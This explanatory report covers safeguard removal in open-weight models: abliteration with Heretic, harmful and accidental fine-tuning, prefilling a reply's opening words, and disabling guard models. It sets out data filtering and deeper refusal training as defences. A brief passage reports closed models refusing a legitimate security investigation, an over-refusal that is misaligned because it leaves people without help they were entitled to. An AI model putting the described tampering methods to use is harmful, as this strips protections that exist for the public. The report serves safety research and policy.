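# Safeguard removal in open-weight AI models: why developers call it a known technical challenge, and what can be done about it

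## The May 2026 tests and what Google and Meta said

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads one can undo that training. On 25 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that this now takes little work, based on tests by the newspaper and by Alice, an AI security company that checks models for their developers. The Irish Times also ran the report, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

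The Financial Times itself removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a free program called Heretic that automates the removal and needing no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing payment-card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Heretic uses a method called abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing but keeps most of its other abilities. Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release in 2025.

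Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, told the newspaper that removing a model's safeguards once took an informed and persistent person but is now much easier for the average person. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News, Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, said that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now do what used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory.

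The May tests are thin evidence because the newspaper published examples without a count of the requests it tried or a specialist's verdict on whether the answers were correct. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, provided better numbers in October 2026. Its benchmark gives each model a score out of 100 for how consistently it refuses requests that a terrorist might make, with more weight on the more serious subjects. Llama 3.1 8B, an older relative of Llama 3.3, scored 97 as Meta released it and about 3 after abliteration, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using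 the models.

Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts Heretic, before it gave its findings to the newspaper. In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the maker first, so that the maker can fix it before it becomes public. A warning would have helped less here, because Meta and Google could not have changed the copies of Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 that people had already downloaded, but it might have led to fuller answers from the companies.

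### What the companies answered

Google told the Financial Times that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models". It added that it puts its own open models through "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before releasing them, to help avoid "troubling examples" of this sort. However, the newspaper's examples came from a copy of Gemma 3 that somebody had altered. Testing the original model can show that it refuses, but only tests on an altered copy would be relevant to those examples. In the statements the newspaper printed, Google did not say whether its evaluations include such tests.

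Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said that Meta assesses what its open models can do before releasing them, and withholds any version it deems a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. The person was describing Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the framework in its present form that April. Llama 3.3 is older than that, so the remark describes Meta's current policy, and we can learn little from it about how the company assessed the model whose safeguards the newspaper removed.

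GitHub replied that it prohibits "content that directly supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns" but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and, on balance, helps the security community. This matches GitHub's published rules on malware and exploits, but those rules cover attacks on computers. They define harm as downtime, data loss, physical damage and the like, and don't mention AI models. Heretic doesn't break into anyone's system, since users run it on files that the developer chose to release. GitHub was therefore answering by analogy, and the analogy is open to doubt. Defenders learn from exploit code where their own systems are weak, but it's less obvious what they learn from another stripped model when thousands already exist.

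Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies on 8 October, and Meta responded that month to CBS News about a different model, Llama 3.1. CBS News paraphrased Meta as saying that the model undergoes safety evaluations and risk assessments, including an adversarial simulation, that its use policy prohibits harmful or illegal uses, and that Meta publishes research and guides on responsible deployment. A use policy restrains only people who intend to follow it. The adversarial simulation would be more relevant if the simulated adversary could change the model's weights, but CBS News does not report whether it could.

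### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Judging these answers requires a rough idea of how a model is trained to refuse requests. NPR's report compares a model's weights to the knobs and dials on a machine. Training sets these weights, and a modern model has billions of them (the "8B" in Llama 3.1 8B stands for eight billion).

Most of that happens in the main training run, which developers call pre-training. The model works through trillions of tokens, or word fragments, while the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text better. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier experiments, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that a model picks up most of its core knowledge at this stage, including chemistry and programming. The resulting model can continue a text on almost any subject, but developers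 have not yet trained it how to behave.

Further training does that. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. It starts with fine-tuning, or further training on a relatively small set of examples, in this case ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Refusal training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes what the model will say but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

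Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on different examples to remove its refusals, or use abliteration to edit the weights directly. Both are forms of tampering, which means any change to a released model's weights or internal workings that weakens its safeguards or adds harmful abilities. Tampering differs from a jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that the model doesn't refuse it (NPR's report mentions requests posed as poems). Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but the user has to get past the safeguards each time, while tampering lasts and affects everyone who receives a copy of the model.

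A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Users exchange text with the model but never have its weights. This lets the developer put a second set of safeguards around the model. It can screen inputs and outputs with a separate classifier, called a guard model. It can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer can publish a guard model alongside open weights too. Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but they also call such filters trivial to disable, and anyone who has the model can run it without them.

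So when a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguards included are those inside the weights, and Heretic removes those. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) told companies building on them that in some settings they would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products. An honest business may well do so, but this advice doesn't stop anyone else from using the models without those safeguards.

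### Why a released model cannot be recalled

OpenAI has released models both ways, and two episodes from 2025 show what the difference amounts to in practice.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a closed model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty version lasted about five days in all. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly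 users at the time.

OpenAI's tests had failed to catch the fault before launch, but the company could still fix it because the model ran on its own machines. OpenAI could see how people were using the update, change the model's instructions without touching the weights, and then replace the weights for all users at once, whether or not they wanted the change.

OpenAI can do none of this with gpt-oss. The model card acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Casper and colleagues, who compare the two releases, put the larger gpt-oss model at more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. If OpenAI took the files down, the model would be harder to find, but existing copies would still work and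 their owners could keep sharing them.

Publishing a corrected version does not solve this either. If OpenAI had found a dangerous flaw in gpt-oss and released a fix, careful users would have switched to the new version, but anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw would have kept the old file. The developer may also never learn of a flaw, because these models run on users' own computers and send no data back.

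Google is in the same position on a larger scale. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* on 20 August that the Gemma models had passed one billion downloads. The number of users is smaller, and unknown, because one person or company can download the same files many times. Google released the newest generation on 2 April under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone modify the models and pass them on (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed its safeguards within 90 minutes of release. If his account is right, a developer who noticed a serious mistake on the afternoon of the launch would already have been too late.

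The permanence is also much of what people value in open models. A researcher can study one for a year without fear that the developer will change or withdraw it. A developer able to recall a dangerous model could also recall a harmless one. Casper and colleagues count independent research and a wider spread of power among the benefits of open models. Weidmann makes the argument about power more sharply, telling NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position becomes permanent.

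### Google's sentence as three claims

The phrase "a known technical challenge facing all open models" contains three claims that are not equally well supported: that the problem is known, that it is technical, and that it affects every open model.

The word "known" is hard to dispute. Casper and colleagues cite experiments going back to 2023 in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had seemed fairly safe, sometimes even when the training examples were harmless. OpenAI published its warning about gpt-oss more than nine months before the Financial Times ran its test. But a company that released a model knowing that others would remove its safeguards can fairly be asked what it left out of the training data, whether it tested a copy with the safeguards removed, and what result would have made it withhold the weights.

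The word "technical" is harder to accept without qualification. The weakness does lie in how models learn to refuse, and better methods may make tampering slower and more expensive, but Casper and colleagues doubt that they can do more. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make the work onerous. If they are right, no engineering fix will ever solve the problem, and much depends on choices by developers, platforms and governments. Most of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations concern such choices. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), the group wants developers not to release a model that fails a common test. It also wants the companies that host models to keep copies with safeguards removed out of search results if they fail an independent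 test, and to verify the identity of anyone who requests those copies.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, which presents the pilot run of the same group's benchmark, is more careful than Google's phrase "all open models". It says guardrails are "probably" removable for all open-weight models. All 13 abliterated models failed the October test. That result is consistent, but the sample was small and included only models that somebody had already managed to strip of their guardrails, so it cannot rule out that some models resist removal.

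Even if every open model can be stripped of its refusals, models may differ greatly in how much effort that takes and in what the stripped model can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI removed dangerous material from the data used to train gpt-oss. Ethayarajh said it was "not clear at all" that leaving out harmful data makes a model well behaved, and warned that such a model might be too naive to notice malicious use. His objection concerns the model's behaviour, but abliteration already removes the refusals and cannot supply knowledge the model never acquired. Experiments can settle whether filtering keeps that knowledge out, a question Google's sentence does not address because it concerns only refusals.

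Nobody can recall a released model, so each measure has a point after which it is too late or much less effective. Casper and colleagues arrange the technical measures by stage of a model's life, from choosing training data to tracing copies. The measures below follow that order and include steps that platforms and operators can take.

| Moment | Measures | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data filtering: removing dangerous material so that the model never learns it | Developer |
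| Before release | Unlearning (training the finished model to lose particular knowledge) and training that makes tampering harder; worst-case evaluation of a copy that testers have altered; the decision whether to publish the weights, and in what steps | Developer, outside testers |
| After release | Tracing altered copies; restricting them on hosting platforms; guard models and monitoring wherever a model runs as a service | Developer, hosting platforms, operators |

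## Why refusals can be removed from released weights

Refusal training does not remove a model's dangerous knowledge. It mainly changes how the model begins a reply, so a small amount of further training can undo it, sometimes by accident. A developer can add a filter around the model, but whoever runs the model can turn it off. These weaknesses come from the ordinary way of building a chat model, and researchers have found them in models from several companies.

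### Capability and willingness

It is hard to train a model to be good at chemistry without also teaching it dangerous chemistry. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports on the pilot run of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. It points out that a system trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will also understand explosives. Refusal training acts on a model's willingness to help, which the article distinguishes from the capability that limits what help the model could give.

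Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a small set of harmful questions and answers. Both models then complied with most of a separate set of 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of misuse. The training set was far too small to teach them so many subjects, so they must already have learned most of the material. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness but did not check whether they would work, so it is unclear how much of the material was correct.

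Abliteration gets a similar result, CBS News explains, by finding and cancelling the patterns in a model's weights that go with recognising and refusing harmful requests. The altered model can also lose some of its other abilities. *Guardrails Under Test* describes the outcome as uncertain for the largest models, although researchers have demonstrated a targeted removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights.

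### What the October 2026 benchmark measured

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark directly tests models' willingness to answer dangerous requests. For the October edition, the group gave each model 627 requests for information a terrorist would need to plan an attack. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which relies on WIRED's account of the group's report, describes them as just over 200 requests asked in three ways. The user openly declared a terrorist purpose in one round and claimed to be a safety researcher in another, while in a third the request was part of a clandestine operation. The group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

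A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Of the ranked models, 81 failed, another 51 gave some useful advice without failing, and two, both from Anthropic, passed provisionally. Because a model can fail for one bad answer even if it refused hundreds of other requests, the number of failures is a poor measure of how badly the typical model did. LBC's account gives more informative figures: 41 models gave at least four answers that a terrorist could use without further information, and 24 gave a complete answer to a user who had declared an intention to cause mass harm.

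The best evidence for why refusals can be removed comes from comparing a model with its own altered copy, because the two share almost all of their training. In one such comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 97 to about 3. Falcon3-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99 as released. When the researchers asked it how to make a terrorist group's fake charity look legitimate, it refused and suggested volunteering for a real charity, while an altered copy offered 12 tactics. Both are small models, but the change in each suggests that much of their high scores depended on something an edit could remove.

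*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a separate study of modified models on Hugging Face, found a smaller difference. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the study's unsafe requests, and modified ones with 74.1%. The two studies used different requests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the second study's results suggest that some modifications remove refusals less completely than others.

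Intact models also refuse some requests that they are evidently able to answer, depending on who the user claims to be. A user who claimed to be a safety researcher got a usable answer 16.9% of the time, against just under 2% for a user who claimed to be a terrorist. Adam Hadley, the group's founder, told The National that such a model has not been made safe but "has been made polite". The models' behavior is partly defensible, since real researchers do ask these questions and a model that always refused them would be less useful. However, a model cannot check whether a user is a researcher.

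Openness alone does not seem to weaken a model's refusals. CBS News reports that intact open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, although ENTER.CO says large companies' closed models did better on average. In the pilot of 27 models, Falcon3 ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude.

The benchmark tests only whether models are willing to answer. Whether anyone could act on an answer also depends on its accuracy and on the user's skill, materials and chances of getting caught. In the pilot, the group also compared some answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results, and the group judged that nine had produced accurate, usable instructions. These findings do not show that a novice could have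 carried out the instructions.

A low score is also a poor guide to whether a model is harmful on balance. Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that a refusal can block legitimate work. When his company investigated the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models misidentified the investigation as an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Hugging Face hosts altered models, so Jernite has an interest in the argument, but his example supports it.

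Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest, since it wants governments and developers to pay for benchmarks like its own. Hadley put the benchmark's cost at $500, so another group could afford to repeat it.

### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly changes the opening of a model's reply on a dangerous subject. They compared the chat models of small versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their base models, which had been through pre-training but not refusal training.

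Their method relies on the way a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers gave the chat model and the base model the same harmful request, followed by the same opening portion of a harmful answer. They then compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token, using a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

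$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *k*, and *v* runs over every possible next token. π is the probability that a model assigns to that token. The divergence at a position is zero if both models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities move apart.

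Across 330 harmful requests, the chat model diverged from the base model much more in the first few tokens of the answer than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

A second experiment shows why changing the opening is enough to make a model look safe. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the *base* model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had been trained to refuse, but both had learned from ordinary text that people who begin with an apology and a refusal seldom go on to give the instructions.

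The arithmetic of probabilities makes this an easy shortcut. If *h* is a harmful reply and *h*<sub>1</sub> is its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The model then almost never gives the reply in an ordinary test, but if the first token does appear, the rest can be as likely to follow as it was before that training.

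Qi and colleagues also explain why the usual training does not reach past the opening words of a reply. People who write example answers for fine-tuning do not begin dangerous instructions and then refuse mid-sentence, so the training data contains no late refusals. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies that the model itself writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever begins a harmful reply, so there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

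The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on harmful examples. The training changed the first few tokens of the model's answers the most, and six updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

This alone shows only a correlation. To test whether the opening was responsible, the researchers repeated the harmful fine-tuning with a penalty on large changes to the first five tokens. With the penalty, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without it, and Gemma did so 1.9% of the time, compared with 81.6%. This is strong evidence that the opening matters, but the penalty can't protect released weights, because it works only if the person fine-tuning the model applies it. Qi and colleagues recommend it to companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own machines.

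The divergence describes a model's output, so a change confined to the first few words does not prove that refusal occupies only a small part of the weights. Both models are also small and now old, and developers may have changed their methods since.

### Training models to refuse later in a reply

If refusals are weak because they depend on the opening words, a developer might try training the model to refuse at any point in its reply. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They also trained it on ordinary requests, paired with the model's original answers, to keep it useful.

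The change helped against attacks that don't alter the weights. When the researchers started a reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the retrained one in 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. Adding computer-generated strings of text to a request also worked less often on the retrained model, though on one set of requests it still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The retrained model was only slightly less useful in general.

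Harmful fine-tuning still broke the retrained model's safeguards, although less thoroughly in several cases. Fine-tuning is the more important test for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can keep training it.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) continued this line of work by measuring how strongly different training methods suppress each token of an unsafe reply. In three models, its method produced about three times as much total suppression as a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary refusal training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models were also less likely to give an unsafe answer when the reply began with harmful words.

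*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model's internal state still distinguishes harmful from harmless text long after the model has stopped refusing. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the internal state at that point. The signal separating harmful from harmless text grew clearer as the reply went on, and was far clearer at the inserted marker than in the words the model was writing. A company hosting a model could use this signal to stop a harmful answer partway through. But the check happens while the model is running, so someone running a downloaded copy could leave it out.

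Both papers report their authors' own tests, while the independent evidence concerns released models. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) announced that university researchers and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Those tests show that the safeguards developers were shipping did not hold, but they don't rule out the experimental methods, which may not have been used in any of the 21 models. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a model would need refusals so closely tied to its abilities that removing one would destroy the other, and says that no open-weight laboratory has convincingly demonstrated this in public. Researchers have also tried training methods designed specifically to withstand tampering.

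### Losing refusals by accident

Many people fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, such as summarising documents or answering customers' questions. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that this can weaken refusals even when the new training examples contain nothing harmful. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on widely used collections of everyday instructions, the models answered harmful requests more often in every case they tried.

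In a 2024 paper, the group repeated the exercise with narrower tasks and got more mixed results. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered before and after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Model | What the fine-tuning taught | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Following everyday instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Llama 2 | Following everyday instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
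| Llama 2 | Answering questions about images | 0% | 18.8% | Qi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Llama 2 | Summarising conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama 2 | Writing database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Llama 2 | Solving maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemma 1.1 | Summarising conversations | 1.8% | 2.0% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
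| Gemma 1.1 | Writing database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemma 1.1 | Solving maths problems | 1.8% | 2.9% | Qi and colleagues, 2024 |

Gemma barely changed, while Llama 2 lost a good deal on two tasks and little on the third. The risk of accidental loss therefore varies with the model and the task, and a business cannot tell in advance how large the loss will be. Gemma was still vulnerable to deliberate tampering, and the same version answered more than 80% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

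The 2023 paper suggests two explanations for the loss. New training may overwrite some of the model's earlier training. Alternatively, being helpful may conflict with refusing, so that training on hundreds of compliant answers makes the model more likely to comply with any request. Refusals weakened most consistently on subjects including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

Someone who wants to keep a model's refusals can limit how much further training weakens them. When the researchers mixed examples of refusals into GPT-3.5 Turbo's everyday training data, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. The penalty on changes to the opening words did better in the 2024 tests. With it, Llama 2 answered only 3.2% of harmful requests after training on summaries, and it learned the task almost as well. An honest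 business has good reason to use a method like this, provided that it knows about the problem. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns a chat model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the refusals that came with it and never tests them again.

More recent guidance treats the risk as established. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the accidents that developers of open models should plan for, though it relies on the earlier research and reports no new test. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models.

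### Filters and jailbreaks

A guard model can work however well or badly the main model has learned to refuse, but it depends on the software that connects the two. On a hosted service, the company runs that software, so the user cannot skip the checks. Someone who downloads the main model chooses the software and can leave the checks out. For this reason, Casper and colleagues exclude filters from their list of technical problems specific to open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out a similar weakness in labels that mark text or images as made by AI, because a hosted service can add them to whatever it produces, but a local user does not have to.

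Anyone who controls the software running a model can also choose how its replies begin, without changing the weights. In Qi and colleagues' 2024 tests, supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised the success rate of harmful requests to the chat models from near zero to more than 50%. Some hosted services have also allowed users to do this, but a company can withdraw the feature.

A person who jailbreaks a hosted model has much less control over it than someone who has the weights, because they can change only their prompts. If a prompt works, the company can train the model to resist it or block it with a filter, and the user then has to find another.

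Jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning both work partly because refusal is concentrated in the opening of a reply. Many jailbreaks try to get the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, so training Llama 2 to refuse even partway through a reply made it harder to jailbreak. But the same training failed to stop harmful fine-tuning, so a developer cannot take a model's resistance to jailbreaks as evidence that its refusals will survive the release of its weights.

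Hosted fine-tuning falls between the two cases. In the 2023 experiments, training chosen by customers weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals even though the weights never left OpenAI's machines. But OpenAI could still inspect the training data, mix in examples of refusals, test the finished model and decline to run it.

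## Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering rests on the idea that removing a model's refusals gains an attacker little if the model never learned anything dangerous. The attacker would still have to find suitable documents and train the model on them, which is much more work than running Heretic.

Developers have to filter the data before training because, as Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier research, they struggle to remove or substantially change what a model has already learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, adds that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where people use a model through an interface its developer monitors; nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

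### Building a filter

The blog post introduces a study of the same name, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a filter, trained models with and without it, and published their code, so their work shows what each step involves.

A developer first has to choose what the model should not learn. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned about biological weapons, but as a safer stand-in they used the subjects of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be close to hazardous biology without being hazardous themselves. The team that built the test had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the researchers examples of what to remove and what to keep.

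The main training collection held about 410 million documents, far too many to examine closely, so the researchers next ran a first screening. They used a language model to list 6,178 technical terms from the papers on the unwanted subjects, and a simple text search flagged every document that contained at least two of them. This cleared about 92% of the collection with very little computation.

A word list can't distinguish a news story about a vaccine from a laboratory method, so a classifier can review the documents the list flags. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small classifier on nearly 200,000 examples. It estimates the probability that a document is about the unwanted subject, and the developer chooses the threshold at which documents are removed. They set the threshold at about 1% because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing relevant ones. With a threshold of 50%,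 the same system removed less than 1% of the main collection.

The developer then has to replace the text that the filter removed, because a model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. In a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text, they also filled the gaps with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the data about the same.

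After that, the developer trains the model from scratch and tests it on the filtered subject, on other subjects, and again after tampering. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering pipeline, including building the classifier, used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model. But each training run took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and the project's computing contract for these runs was $476,000.

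### Why filters remove so much harmless text

Dangerous documents are rare, so even an accurate filter removes mostly harmless ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a collection holds 500 million documents, 0.1% of them hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would remove 475,000 hazardous documents and about 5 million harmless ones.

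| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 500,000 | 499,500,000 |
| Removed | 475,000 | 4,995,000 |
| Left in | 25,000 | 494,505,000 |

The filter removes more than ten harmless documents for each hazardous one, and 25,000 hazardous documents still remain in the training data. If these repeat facts from the hazardous documents it removed, the model may learn much of the dangerous material anyway.

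Adding a second stage can reduce the number of harmless documents lost, but it also lets some hazardous ones back in, so a developer has to decide which error matters more. Suppose a classifier reviews only the removed documents and restores 90% of the harmless ones and 2% of the hazardous ones. The loss of harmless documents falls to about 500,000, while the number of hazardous documents left in the training data rises to 34,500.

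The word list in *Deep Ignorance* also flagged many unrelated documents. In a test, it caught 98% of the documents on the unwanted subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about them. More than a third of the test documents were on those subjects, far more than one would expect on the web, so false alarms probably made up a much larger share of the documents flagged in the actual training data.

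Unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so filtering smaller pieces of text can reduce how much harmless text is discarded. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced the unwanted ability just as much and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

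O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and focused on two versions of the filter. The strict version used only the word list and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main collection (about 35 million) and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The milder version filtered the main collection the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

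| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject, multiple choice (guessing gives 25%) | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Filtered subject, without seeing the options together (guessing gives 25%) | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The second row is more convincing. Multiple-choice tests reward good guessing, and always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. So the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each possible answer separately, and the filtered models did about as well as chance on it.

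The paper's summary reports no loss of unrelated abilities, which slightly overstates the strict filter's results. That filter lowered the general average by half a point and the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by 1.7 points. With the milder filter, the general average was higher than with no filter. These differences are small, and standard tests may miss other effects of removing so much text.

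The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They fine-tuned them on the 24,453 papers, going through the set twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. Defences added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as the best of those defences they tried. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those defences but did not change the filtered models' scores on the unwanted subject.

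O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this is enough. They point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good documents will be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure is an uncertain guide to an attacker's costs, because it includes the work of writing test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, but material that is actually dangerous may be harder to collect than papers on a safe stand-in.

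The models were also weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chat assistants. A better attack might have recovered more. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that short fine-tuning runs on the same models could erase the filtered model's advantage, though they limit this conclusion to the runs they made.

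### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's filter had a more modest effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built six classifiers and chose one that uses a small language model, because the most accurate one needed too much compute to run on all the data. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

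Filtering lowered the score on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% and 50% of the above-chance score on multiple-choice questions. The two studies used different questions and models, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between their results is smaller than the raw scores suggest. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had less of this knowledge to begin with. The filtered model showed no significant loss of general abilities, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, which they list as future work.

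One classifier was the most accurate on artificial documents written by a language model. When the researchers used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Developers therefore can't be sure that a filter works until they have trained a model on the filtered data.

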